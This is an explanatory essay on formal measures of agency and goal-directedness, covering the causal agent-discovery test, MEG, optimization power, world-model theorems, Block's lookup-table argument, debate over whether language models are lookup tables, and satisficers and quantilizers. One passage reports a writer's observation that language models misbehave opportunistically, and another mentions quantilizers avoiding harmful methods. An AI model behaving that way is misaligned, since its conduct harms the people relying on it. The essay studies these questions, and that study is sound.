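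It also classifies most policies that come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, as non-agents. Once training ends and engineers freeze a policy, it keeps responding as before even if its actions now have different effects. Training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent.

The rock would also be part of an agent if a plumber had chosen it for its size. Filan's bottle cap would likewise be part of an agent that includes its designer. In the forum discussion of *Discovering Agents*, one reader asked about spinal reflexes. A member of the team replied that a reflex results from a decision by evolution, since humans would have evolved a different one in a different world. The same person hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves and don't just inherit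 agency from whatever made them. A human would qualify, but an ant probably wouldn't.

Including the creation process in the analysis explains why a thermostat suits its room, but it doesn't help predict what an installed thermostat will do if someone rewires the heater. To predict that, an observer needs to know whether the thermostat alone is an agent. The two verdicts are useful for different questions, so calling something an agent is informative only if the observer says where she drew the system's boundary.

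The choice of variables within that boundary also matters. *Discovering Agents* gives an example whose variables are a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeler leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if she instead leaves out the correctness of the readings. Each description is reasonable, but the algorithms provide no way to choose among them.

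### Criticism from the developers of MEG

MacDermott and Everitt worked on both *Discovering Agents* and MEG, the measure of how well a goal predicts behavior. In an appendix to the later paper, MacDermott and colleagues criticize the earlier method, mainly because it doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. The mouse in their cheese example has essentially the same causal structure as the mouse on ice, but no variable is labeled "mechanism". The algorithm finds an agent only when someone adds the labels.

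The repeated game offers a partial answer, because whatever stays fixed across rounds while the system learns is a mechanism. This works for a mouse in a laboratory. But as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *Discovering Agents*, people can change their policy after a single event, and others may expect them to. The events of a round then cannot be cleanly separated from the rules that govern it.

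Another objection is that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer. A mouse that adapts slightly and one that adapts perfectly both count as agents, whereas Dennett's intentional stance, which inspired both papers, suggests that agency is a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method treats utilities as variables in the world rather than as hypotheses about the system.

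*Discovering Agents* describes its algorithm as theoretical and hard to apply in practice. A member of the team roughly estimated that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables. That estimate counts only the pairs of variables to test. To rule out an arrow between two variables, the procedure as written must also try every combination of values for the remaining variables. Ten variables with two values each give 90 ordered pairs, with 256 combinations for each pair. In a separate reply, a team member conceded that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment, and said the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts. An experiment that is possible in principle can settle what a claim about agency means, even if nobody runs it.

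MEG has the opposite weakness, because a score describes behavior only in the situations where someone measured it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring behavior under interventions might fix this, but the mouse on ice shows that the result depends on how an experimenter does the scoring. Applying their definition to a mouse that learns where the cheese usually is, and to one that always goes right, gives these scores in nats:

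| | Cheese usually right | Cheese usually left | Both cases as one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns where the cheese usually is | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

In the first column, the mice behave identically. In the second, only one of them has adapted, but MEG still gives both the same score, because a mouse that reliably does worse than chance scores as highly as one that reliably does better. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give the habitual mouse −0.69 here. The third column treats the two arrangements as equally likely and assumes the mouse knows which one it faces. One utility function and one value of β now have to explain its behavior in both. The habitual mouse gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, so its score is zero.

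Combining the cases makes MEG's results match those of the causal test for these mice, without requiring anyone to label mechanisms. It would also give an intermediate score to a mouse that adapts imperfectly. But the experimenter still has to decide which changes to include. A mouse that adapts when the cheese moves but not when the ice changes would get the maximum score in this table.

### What a system must know to adapt well

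The causal test checks whether a policy responds to a change. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study what a system must have learned if it always responds well. In their setup, the system is told what has changed and has to choose a good policy without further training. Even a frozen policy can do this if it takes a description of the change as an input.

In their example, a doctor who sorts patients by risk moves to a ward where everyone has received some treatment. She can't try random decisions and watch the results, so she has to work out what the treatment has done. If it lowers fever without curing infection, a normal temperature is no longer a sign of health. She therefore needs to know that infection causes fever, not only that the two usually occur together.

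Richens and Everitt prove a general version for nearly all decision problems in which the best policy depends on the environment and the decision doesn't alter anything else that affects the utility. They consider local changes, which alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, and random mixtures of such changes. If a system chooses optimally after every such change and mixture, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences its utility.

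The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best choice switches. Suppose the doctor can't tell the patients apart and should label a patient high-risk if the patient is more likely than not to be infected. A share r of the ward is already infected, and an accident then exposes a random share m of all the patients, infecting any who weren't already infected. The chance that a given patient is infected becomes m + (1 − m)r, and the doctor should switch labels when this chance passes 1/2. If she switches at m = 0.375, an observer can infer that r is 0.2.

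A second theorem covers policies that are not optimal. A policy's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible. If a correct label is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.1, she might switch labels anywhere between a 45 and a 55 percent chance of infection. The same observation then shows only that r is between 0.12 and 0.28. In general, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to regret while regret is small, and weak causal links may be undetectable. Conversely, an accurate causal model contains enough information to find a good policy after any such change.

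Unlike *Discovering Agents*, these theorems treat adaptation as a matter of degree. But they require a system to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and they don't cover the mouse on ice, whose choice affects its position. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for systems that act on their environment. It considers an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and shows how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. This method infers a world model from a policy and its goals, whereas MEG infers a goal from a policy and its environment.

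Suppose the mouse can walk back to the middle square after each move. An experimenter gives it a goal that covers 100 attempts to go right. The mouse can meet the goal either by moving as intended at most k times or by doing so more than k times, and it must commit to one of these with its first move. It can't control when it slips, so its choice is a bet. If it knows the ice, it bets on "more than k" when k is below 75 and on "at most k" when k is 75 or higher. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the mouse moves as intended with probability 0.75.

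If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues show that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in a sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. With P = 0.75 and n = 201, the error is at most 0.043 for an optimal agent, and 0.061 for one that may succeed only half as often as an optimal agent. We can therefore still recover an accurate model from an agent that fails often, if it can pursue long enough goals. But if the agent's goals concern only the next step, we can't derive such a model even from optimal behavior.

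That proof assumes an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions, but requires δ to be below 1/2 for agents that randomize. This limit is needed because a mouse that tossed a coin to choose its bet would always do at least half as well as the best possible mouse, even if it knew nothing about the ice.

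In these results, saying that an agent has a *world model* means only that someone with access to its policy could work out how the environment behaves. The agent doesn't have to store that information separately or consult it before acting, so the theorems would apply equally to a planner and to a sufficiently large table of stored responses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

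## Small decision problems on which the measures agree and disagree

Optimization power (OP) and known-utility MEG can both be stated in bits, and they measure the same quantity for some very simple choices, but not in general. Suppose a contestant can see into eight boxes, which hold prizes worth 0 to 7, and always takes the best. Someone drawing at random would do that well one time in eight, so the contestant's OP is −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits.

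For a single decision among n actions, MEG in bits is the average of

log₂ (n × probability that the best-fitting model gives to the action taken)

Only one policy is optimal here, so the best-fitting model predicts the contestant's choice with certainty. The score is log₂(8 × 1), which is again 3 bits.

The table adds six other choosers. The signed version of MEG is negative when a system does worse than random choice.

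| What the system does | OP | MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best of eight prizes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Takes the worst of eight prizes | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Takes the middle one of three prizes worth 0, 3 and 4 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Tosses a coin between the best and worst of those three | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Always presses the same one of the seven buttons, out of eight, that open a vault | 10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
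| Presses one of the eight vault buttons at random | 8.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses the only one of eight settings that keeps some plants alive | 0.15 | 3 | 3 |

### Taking the worst prize every time

A contestant who always takes the empty box gets an OP of zero, since every outcome is at least that good and −log₂(8/8) = 0. The MEG is still 3 bits because β can be negative. In the limit as β goes to −∞, the model always picks the lowest-value box, so it predicts this contestant perfectly.

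MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the ground that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance was an accident. Someone who finds the empty box every time is no more likely to be choosing at random than someone who always finds the best one. For readers who would rather call such a system negatively goal-directed, they suggest multiplying MEG by the sign of

expected utility of the policy − expected utility of choosing at random

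The score is then −3 bits, and the two measures rank the contestants in the same order. A contestant who picks at random has a signed MEG of 0 and an average OP of 1.09 bits, and so ranks between the other two on both measures.

The disagreement is therefore over a convention, and an observer could also remove it by calculating OP under both the given ranking and its reverse, then keeping the higher figure. The contestant who takes the empty box would then score 3 bits on both measures. Which convention is better depends on the purpose. With a sign reversed in its code, Flint's robot carries the ball uphill as reliably as it used to carry it downhill. An unsigned score measures that reliability, but an observer who wants to know the direction needs a signed score.

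### A sure prize against a gamble

With three prizes worth 0, 3 and 4, always taking the middle one has an expected utility of 3. Tossing a coin between the other two has an expected utility of 2, which is lower than the 2.33 from a random choice among all three. But OP ranks the coin toss above always taking the middle prize. The middle prize scores −log₂(2/3) = 0.58 bits, while the coin toss scores 1.58 bits half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.79.

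To find the MEG of the sure choice, the observer looks for the soft-optimal policy with an expected utility of 3. It gives the three prizes weights of 1, e^(3β) and e^(4β), and its expected utility is 3 when e^(4β) = 3. The probabilities are then 0.159, 0.363 and 0.478. The contestant always takes the middle prize, so the score is log₂(3 × 0.363) = 0.12 bits. For the gamble, the matching policy gives the prizes probabilities of 0.424, 0.304 and 0.272. Half the time the contestant gets the worst prize and half the time the best, so the score is

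½ log₂(3 × 0.424) + ½ log₂(3 × 0.272) = ½ (0.35 − 0.29) = 0.03 bits

The ranking reverses because of the attitude to risk implied by averaging OP. The three prizes have OP scores of 0, 0.58 and 1.58, so the middle prize is only 37 percent of the way from worst to best in OP, although it is 75 percent of the way in utility. Suppose a gamble offers the best prize with probability p and the worst otherwise. Its average OP is higher than that of the sure middle prize whenever p is above 0.37, but its expected utility is higher only when p is above 0.75, so OP and expected utility disagree when p is between those two figures. The baseline can't explain the reversal, because both measures compare the contestant with a random draw from the same three boxes. The sign can't explain it either, because a signed score for the gamble is even lower.

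Altair gave a similar case in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Suppose there are five states, ranked from A (worst) to E (best), and a system in state C can choose between a 30 percent chance of B with a 70 percent chance of D, and a 40 percent chance of A with a 60 percent chance of E. Altair argued that the ranking doesn't determine which to choose, because that depends on how much better E is than D. Yet if the five states are equally likely by default, averaged OP ranks the riskier gamble higher, at 1.39 bits against 1.02. If the states were instead worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two gambles would be exactly equal. Averaging bits treats them as utilities, which favors gambles on the best outcomes because the biggest jump in bits is always near the top. The problem doesn't arise in the deterministic systems Altair works with, because there is nothing to average.

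Some of the proposed alternatives to OP do better on the three prizes.

| Measure | Sure middle prize | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| OP | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| MacDermott and Oldenziel's utility-weighted version | 0 | 0.40 |
| Rarity of the expected utility | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The utility-weighted version still ranks the gamble higher. The middle prize scores zero because the prizes at least that good account for all of the default utility. The third row uses a reader's suggestion to measure how often a default outcome would be worth at least as much as the action's expected utility. The same two prizes in three are worth at least 3 and at least 2, so the two choices tie instead of being reversed. Garrabrant's measure ranks the choices as expected utility does, and its values are close to those of signed MEG. So the reversal comes from scoring outcomes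 by rank and then averaging, and it disappears when a measure starts from the expected utility of the whole action.

### A vault and a greenhouse

Suppose a vault has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being open if nobody touches it, and seven of the eight buttons on its panel will open it. Someone who always presses the same working button gets an OP of 10 bits. Someone who presses a button at random succeeds seven times in eight, for an average of 7/8 × 10 = 8.75 bits. Nearly all of the score therefore comes from having access to the panel, which almost anyone could use to open the vault.

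MEG gives the random presser a score of zero. The deliberate presser's score is also small, because a model that assumes she wants the vault open can't predict which of the seven working buttons she will choose. It gives each a probability of 1/7, so her score is log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits.

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a participant objected to OP with an even simpler panel of two buttons. One produces the best possible world and the other delivers a taco. OP scores pressing the first button far higher, though both are equally easy to press. MEG gives 1 bit for either press if the observer scores it for the result it produces.

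The greenhouse is the opposite case. Left alone, the plants survive a cold night with probability 0.9. A control panel has eight settings, of which one always keeps the plants alive and the other seven kill them. A caretaker who chooses the safe setting has an OP of −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits, because the plants would probably have lived anyway. His MEG is 3 bits, because seven of his eight options would have killed them.

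The vault therefore scores far higher than the greenhouse on OP and far lower on MEG. The order reverses because the baseline was absence for OP and random action for MEG. MacDermott and Oldenziel allow the default to be either what happens if nobody acts or what follows some default action, so an observer can also use random action as the baseline for OP. The vault then opens seven times in eight by default, which gives the deliberate presser an OP of 0.19 bits. The plants survive one time in eight, which gives the caretaker an OP of 3 bits. With this baseline, OP equals MEG in both cases.

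The original scores can be split into two parts, one for access to the panel and one for the choice made there:

| | Access to the panel | Choice of action | Total OP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | 9.81 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Greenhouse | −2.85 | 3 | 0.15 |

The first column compares random action with absence, and the second compares the actual choice with random action. Random use of the greenhouse panel harms the plants on average, but the caretaker's choice slightly more than makes up for that harm. Deciding whether to let a stranger near a panel requires the total of the two columns, while judging what the stranger was trying to do there requires the second column.

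Matching the baselines leaves one smaller discrepancy. The random presser has a MEG of zero but an OP of 7/8 × 0.19 = 0.17 bits, because OP never gives a success a negative score. This doesn't affect how people at the same panel rank, because with only two outcomes both measures rise with the success rate once it is above chance, but it can affect comparisons between panels. If half the buttons worked, a random presser would have a MEG of zero but an OP of 0.5 bits, more than the deliberate presser at the easier vault. Subtracting the score that random action would earn, much as Altair subtracts the score of the starting state, also removes this reversal.

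The reverse adjustment, giving MEG a baseline of absence, isn't possible in general, because the baseline has to be a way of choosing actions. Suppose one of the eight greenhouse settings is to leave everything alone. A sleeping caretaker, or a coat on a hook that the observer has mistaken for a caretaker, then scores 3 bits of goal-directedness toward keeping the plants alive. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem. The bottle cap had a MEG of zero because the observer credited it with only one action, so MEG depends heavily on which actions the observer thinks the system could have taken.

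She also has to decide how finely to divide the actions. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may change if an observer records a decision as one of two options instead of one of many. If she records only whether someone pressed a working button, the deliberate presser's score rises from 0.19 bits to 1. If she records only whether the caretaker chose the safe setting, his score falls from 3 bits to 1, and the difference between the vault and the greenhouse disappears. The random presser now scores 0.46 bits, because he seems to choose "working" over "broken" seven times in eight. OP doesn't change when the baseline is absence, because its calculation doesn't use the actions.

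### Pursuing a goal badly

All of these examples reward success in some way, but a system can have a goal and be bad at reaching it. Adam Shimi makes this point in *Focus* with AlphaGo, which is naturally described as playing to win even though it would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a stronger program. Shimi doesn't think these losses would mean AlphaGo had stopped trying to win, and he sees a weak human player as no less goal-directed than a strong one.

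Scores based on distance from the optimal policy have trouble distinguishing weaker pursuit of a goal from a harder problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the agents' choices diverged further from the optimal policy as the grids became larger and more cluttered, which could have either explanation.

Known-utility MEG makes some allowance for incompetence, because it includes a model for every level of success. Suppose only one of 32 legal moves wins a chess game, and a weak player finds it one time in five. The player's MEG is

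0.2 log₂(32 × 0.2) + 0.8 log₂(32 × 0.8/31) = 0.31 bits

This is far below the maximum of 5, but the signed version is positive too. The essay *Goal-directedness* raises the concern that a player who loses more often than it wins might be better explained as trying to lose. MEG does not support that conclusion here, even though the player loses four games in five, because a random player would lose 31 in 32.

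Known-utility MEG is zero when a system does no better than chance. If AlphaGo loses every game to AlphaZero, its MEG for winning is practically zero, the same as for a player making random moves, who would also lose every game. Known-utility MEG depends only on the expected utility achieved, so it doesn't reflect how well AlphaGo plays in the games it loses. AlphaGo would also score close to zero against an opponent who loses to almost any play, because random moves would win almost as often.

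MEG can be almost zero for someone who gets most of a task right if the utility function gives no credit for partial success. Suppose a lock has ten two-way switches and opens only if all ten are set correctly. Someone who always sets the first nine correctly and the tenth incorrectly never opens it. Her MEG for opening the lock is only log₂(1024/1023), or 0.0014 bits, because 1,023 of the 1,024 possible settings leave it shut. The signed version is negative, as if she were trying very slightly to keep it shut. If the utility function instead counts correct switches, the best-fitting model sets each switch correctly with probability 0.9, and her MEG is 5.3 bits.

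Known-utility MEG can recognize an incompetent pursuer if the observer chooses a utility function that gives partial credit, but the observer must then know what progress toward the goal looks like. Searching for the best utility function doesn't help. If the class of functions is flexible enough, the search will select one that rewards exactly the wrong combination, and the woman at the lock will score 10 bits for pursuing it. *Goal-directedness* gives a similar example, in which a wasp follows the smell of sugar into a trap. Assuming that the wasp wants to be in the trap predicts its path better than assuming that it wants sugar, though nobody believes that it wants to be in the trap.

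Shimi's own measure, focus, compares actions instead of results. It gives a reward of 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere, and takes the set of all policies that reinforcement learning could produce from that reward, including those from early in training. A system's focus is inversely proportional to the distance between its policy and the nearest policy in the set. The woman at the lock agrees with a fully trained policy on nine switches out of ten, so her focus on opening it is high.

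It is hard to decide which half-trained policies to include. If untrained policies count, any policy qualifies as its own starting point, so every policy has maximum focus. Shimi suggested requiring the learner to have updated its estimate for every state at least once. A reader pointed out that this would penalize someone with a sweet tooth for tasting an unfamiliar fruit that turned out to be bitter, since a policy trained on every state would already account for the fruit's bitterness. Shimi accepted the objection but had no replacement condition.

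Focus also handles easily achieved goals worse than MEG does. Someone who always presses a working vault button has maximum focus on opening the vault, though nearly any press would have opened it. Every system has maximum focus on a goal that includes every possible state. Another reader noted that a system devoted to fetching bananas would be maximally focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess". Shimi proposed discounting broad goals by weighting each goal in inverse proportion to its size. MEG needs no separate discount, because a goal that random action often achieves leaves little for the model to predict.

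*Goal-directedness* instead adds the system's limits to the explanation: how far ahead it can search, what it can observe, and what it wrongly believes. One of its examples is an animal that can't distinguish poisonous berries, worth −100, from sweet ones, worth 2. If one berry in ten is poisonous, eating a berry is worth −8.2 on average, so the animal sensibly avoids them all.

MEG can handle this kind of limit if the observer knows about it. If her causal graph shows that the animal can't see the difference, leaving the berries alone is the only optimal policy, and the score is 1 bit. If she assumes that the animal can see it, the score drops to 0.06 bits, because she would expect an animal that saw the difference to eat the sweet ones.

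False beliefs are harder to include, because MEG's model policies are based on the true effects of each action. They cannot represent a wasp that expects to fly home with the sugar. If an observer scored the wasp over many sugar sources, few of them traps, the goal of collecting sugar would do well. For a system that is always wrong in the same way, such as the woman at the lock, the observer has to put the error into the model.

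A researcher who replied to *Focus* described one way to do this for limited foresight. His group models a planner that searches ahead until its budget runs out, then heads for the most promising state it has found. The budget represents effort and the quality of the search represents skill, so a failed plan can still be evidence of a goal. But with enough freedom to choose the limits, an observer could attribute any failure to them. *Goal-directedness* therefore penalizes each explanation for the complexity of the limits and mistaken beliefs it adds.

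## Lookup tables that reach their targets

Suppose an engineer has a planner that always reaches its target. She records its response to every situation it could face, deletes the planner, and installs the list in its place. The new system, a lookup-table policy, finds the current situation in the list and gives the stored response without working out what that response will do. Because the list is complete, nobody can tell the two systems apart by watching them.

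### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to attack the view that a capacity for sensible behavior is enough for intelligence. His imagined machine can converse by typing for up to an hour. Its programmers first write down every possible conversation of that length in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence. After the person's next remark, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far. To make the replies sound like one person's, the programmers might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

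The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the list. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He was writing about intelligence, but a similar argument applies to goals. If having a goal means choosing actions for their effects, the engineer's table has no goal, however often it reaches the target.

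One objection is that the argument would deny intelligence to every machine, since programmers are responsible for all of them. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could give answers its makers never thought of. Another objection is that Block was just redefining "intelligent". He answered with a story about a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until we learn his method, and then we stop giving him credit for the moves.

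Block added in a footnote that a table produced by a cosmic accident, without programmers, would be just as unintelligent, because looking up an answer is equally elementary wherever the list came from. So for Block the table's fault is that it looks its answers up, although the chess story suggests that the fault is borrowing them. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behavior instead of its internal processes. If that is right, the machine is not a counterexample to behaviorism.

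Other objections concern the table's size. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He noted that a branching tree with one stored reply to each remark would avoid much of the duplication. Since only half of the 100 sentences come from the other person, the tree would need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, which is still too many to store. Block answered that an unintelligent machine with the same capacity only has to be logically possible to refute a claim about what intelligence *is*.

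Dennett proposed amending the claim so that a system should count as intelligent only if it gives sensible replies without an exponentially growing search. He took from the AI researchers Newell and Simon the view that the task of intelligence is to prevent such growth. Block replied that this condition concerns internal processing, so accepting it means conceding his main point. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. Some version of his machine might meet it if a system only has to postpone exponential growth long enough to pass the test. But if the condition requires avoiding such growth altogether, people might not meet it either.

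Block's answer to the objection about size works for a question about what a concept means, but it helps less when an observer has to judge a real system by its behavior. No physical table could hold 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, so a system that can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types for an hour is almost certainly doing more than looking up whole conversations.

### Scoring the table

The engineer's table produces the same outcomes as the planner with the same probabilities, so it has the same OP. It also has the same MEG, because MEG depends on a system's action probabilities and surroundings, which are the same for both.

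The agents-and-devices classifier can't distinguish the planner from its copy either, since it uses only behavior. But how it classifies them depends on how large a table an observer would need to describe what they do. In the maze, a full table took 48 bits and a goal only 2, though the goal also needs a planner to turn it into moves. If the planner takes 1,000 bits and the observer has to count them, the table is a much shorter description.

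Tables grow quickly when the right action depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a system acts ten times and makes a yes-or-no observation after each action. The table needs one entry for the first action, two for the second, four for the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth, for a total of 1,023. With four possible moves, each entry takes two bits, so the table takes 2,046 bits, about twice the length of the goal and planner together. The relevant size is that of the shortest adequate table, so a table whose million entries are all "go left" is still easy to describe as a device.

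Orseau and colleagues didn't count the planner's length in their maze experiments, so fewer observations are enough to favor the agent description. Suppose an observer considers devices that can respond to the whole history, and she watches the 1,023-entry table make ten moves, each the only best move for one of four goals. Every context is new, so the device description predicts no better than random guessing. Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, the odds are already about 24,000 to one that the system is an agent. The classifier therefore counts a large table as an agent for the same reason it counts AlphaGo's policy network as one.

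The causal test in *Discovering Agents*, however, would class the table alone as a non-agent, like a frozen policy, because its entries stay the same if someone changes what its actions do. Behavioral measures therefore give different results for the table. Those that score how well a goal predicts what a system does treat it like the planner, but the causal test does not.

The table's origin matters more here than it did for Block. The table and the planner that produced it together count as an agent, as do a thermostat and its designers. A table made by a cosmic accident has no such history, so it isn't part of an agent even though it behaves identically. An observer can usually rule out such an accident, because the chance that 1,023 random entries would all match the planner's is about 1 in 10⁶¹⁶.

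### When the stored responses fail

An observer can try to tell the planner from the table by changing the environment. Suppose a robot has to choose one of eight doors, each leading to a different room. Its charger is equally likely to be in any of the rooms, and a screen shows which one. The planner uses a floor plan to find the right door. The table lists the door the planner chose for each of the eight rooms. Builders then reroute the corridors so that every door leads to a different room than before. The planner receives the new floor plan, but nobody updates the table.

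These are the scores in bits, with a random choice of door as the default for OP. The last column treats the two layouts as equally likely and assumes that the lookup table could have used the floor plan.

| | Planner, either layout | Table, old layout | Table, new layout | Table, both layouts as one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OP | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Signed MEG | 3 | 3 | −0.19 | 0.60 |

OP falls to zero because the table now always chooses a wrong door. Its signed MEG is slightly negative because a random choice would sometimes succeed. In the last column, the table reaches the charger half the time. If the observer's causal graph instead shows that the table has no access to the floor plan, the table's MEG in that column rises to 2 bits, since nothing could do better without the plan.

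Unknown-utility MEG can fail to detect the failure, as it did for the woman at the lock. If the utility function may depend on both which room the robot enters and which room has the charger, the table still scores 3 bits in the new layout because the table's mistakes are perfectly regular.

The classifier's result can reverse as more days are observed. Suppose the charger spends five days in each room before the building work and five in each room afterward. The formulas of Orseau and colleagues, applied to eight doors with reaching the charger as the only candidate goal, favor the agent description of the table by 50 nats after the first 40 days. After all 80 days, they favor the device description by 56 nats, because the table is still as predictable as before but the goal of reaching the charger no longer explains its behavior. For the planner, they favor the agent description by more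 than 100 nats after 80 days.

So OP, known-utility MEG and the classifier can distinguish these two systems only if someone changes the building and includes the results in the score. The causal test can't be run without such a change. Flint's definition of an optimizing system also requires disturbances, though a system that uses a table can recover from many of them. If someone pushes a robot off course, a table that lists a move for every position will still bring it back, but a stored sequence of moves will not.

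The engineer could also enlarge the table. There are 40,320 ways to connect eight doors to eight rooms, so a table that covers every layout and every position of the charger has 322,560 entries, which would take up about 121 kilobytes at 3 bits each. This table would choose the same door as the planner in every layout, so OP, MEG and the classifier would again give the same results for both. Whether the table would pass the causal test depends on how the experimenter models it. She could model the floor plan as selecting one of 40,320 policies, in which case the policy adapts, or as one more input to a single policy that never changes.

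To detect the larger table, she needs a change that its entries don't cover, such as locking some of the doors. Covering every combination of locked doors would multiply the table's size by 256, to about 31 megabytes, and ten more features with two settings each would take it to about 32 gigabytes. Each new kind of change multiplies the table's size, while a planner may need only a slightly longer description of the building. This growth makes the experiment workable, although Block could set aside the objection from size as irrelevant to the concept of intelligence.

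### Are trained networks tables?

A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers can't store 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, so it can't be Block's machine. People who call such models lookup tables usually mean something looser. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a deflationary view on which the models approximate Block's machine and, though they may be more flexible than a fixed table, still rely on shallow correlations. Block himself thought that a hybrid of this kind, with a small number of stored conversations and some tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist, might do as well in the test as most people.

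*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) states the view as a prediction that a model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should matter more, relative to its difficulty, in predicting models' failures than in predicting people's. The standard example compares chess with "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules. This is the same kind of test as rerouting the corridors. It is informative only if someone decides beforehand what counts as sufficiently similar. Otherwise, a defender of the theory can explain any success at chmess by its similarity to chess.

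In 2023, the essay *Against LLM reductionism* replied to an earlier version of the comparison, citing evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and represent the world in ways similar to ours. Inference Magazine's *The Parrot is Dead* makes a related argument from research that traces the circuits, or small internal computations, behind a model's answers. These findings are evidence against rote memorization, but they are weaker evidence about goals, because a network could learn a general method of addition without choosing any action for its effects.

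*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026), a post on LessWrong, compares models to lookup tables while accepting that they compute. In 2019, its writer would have expected systems as capable as those of early 2026 to be ruthless optimizers, and was surprised that they didn't seem to be. The post proposes that a model stores a huge number of short circuits, which share neurons, and selects among them by features it can detect quickly. The model computes each token, or piece of text, in a fixed number of steps, which leaves little room for a long search. The writer also noticed that models often try one strategy after another without learning much from each failure, and that their misbehavior looked opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

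On this account, most of the optimizing may happen during training, just as the planner did its optimizing before the engineer deleted it. The post also cites a 2019 discussion in which Garrabrant allowed for giant lookup tables but required an optimizer somewhere in their causal history. The post's boldest suggestion is that safety training could check the circuits almost one by one. The writer guessed that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits.

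Many readers accepted the description but not the conclusions. One pointed out that enough simple circuits can be combined into almost any program, so checking each one would ensure good behavior only in situations like those seen in training. The writer had argued that a model passes only about ten bits from one step to the next, in the token it has just produced. David Mannheim replied that people have limited short-term memory too and manage anyway. Another reader noted that a model can also consult its internal states from earlier positions in the text, which carry far more than ten bits.

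The objection about combining circuits seems the most damaging, because simple lookups can together form a planner if there is somewhere to store intermediate results. Models that write out long chains of reasoning can store them in that text. The writer conceded that these chains allow far more sequential computation, and that this might make the whole argument moot.

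## Satisficers and quantilizers

The economist Herbert Simon doubted that people make the calculations economic theory assumes. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), he suggested that they often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and take the first satisfactory option they find. For example, someone selling a house might be satisfied with any offer over $15,000. A rational seller would presumably prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to decide on each before seeing the next. A system that accepts any option above a threshold is now called a satisficer.

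Satisficing saves a lot of work. In the published version of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon described two chess positions with about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next eight moves by each side. He could choose a move after examining fewer than 100 of them because he looked only for a clearly winning line.

Satisficing also makes a chess player harder to predict. A player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without checking for another, so the choice depends on which moves the player looks at first, and Simon knew of no theory that predicted this order. He also suggested that the threshold rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a satisficer in an easy environment may end up accepting only the best few.

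Observers often can't tell from results whether people are satisficing or maximizing. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, gave the example of consumers who buy less of something when its price rises. Utility maximizers would do this, but Gary Becker had shown that many other decision rules, including irrational ones, lead to the same pattern. Simon therefore wanted economists to observe people as they decided, second by second if necessary.

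### Taylor's guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as a formal version of satisficing for AI systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution might give the probability that a person would take each action. The utility function is meant to direct the system toward useful results, while the base distribution is meant to steer it away from bizarre methods, such as reducing cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease.

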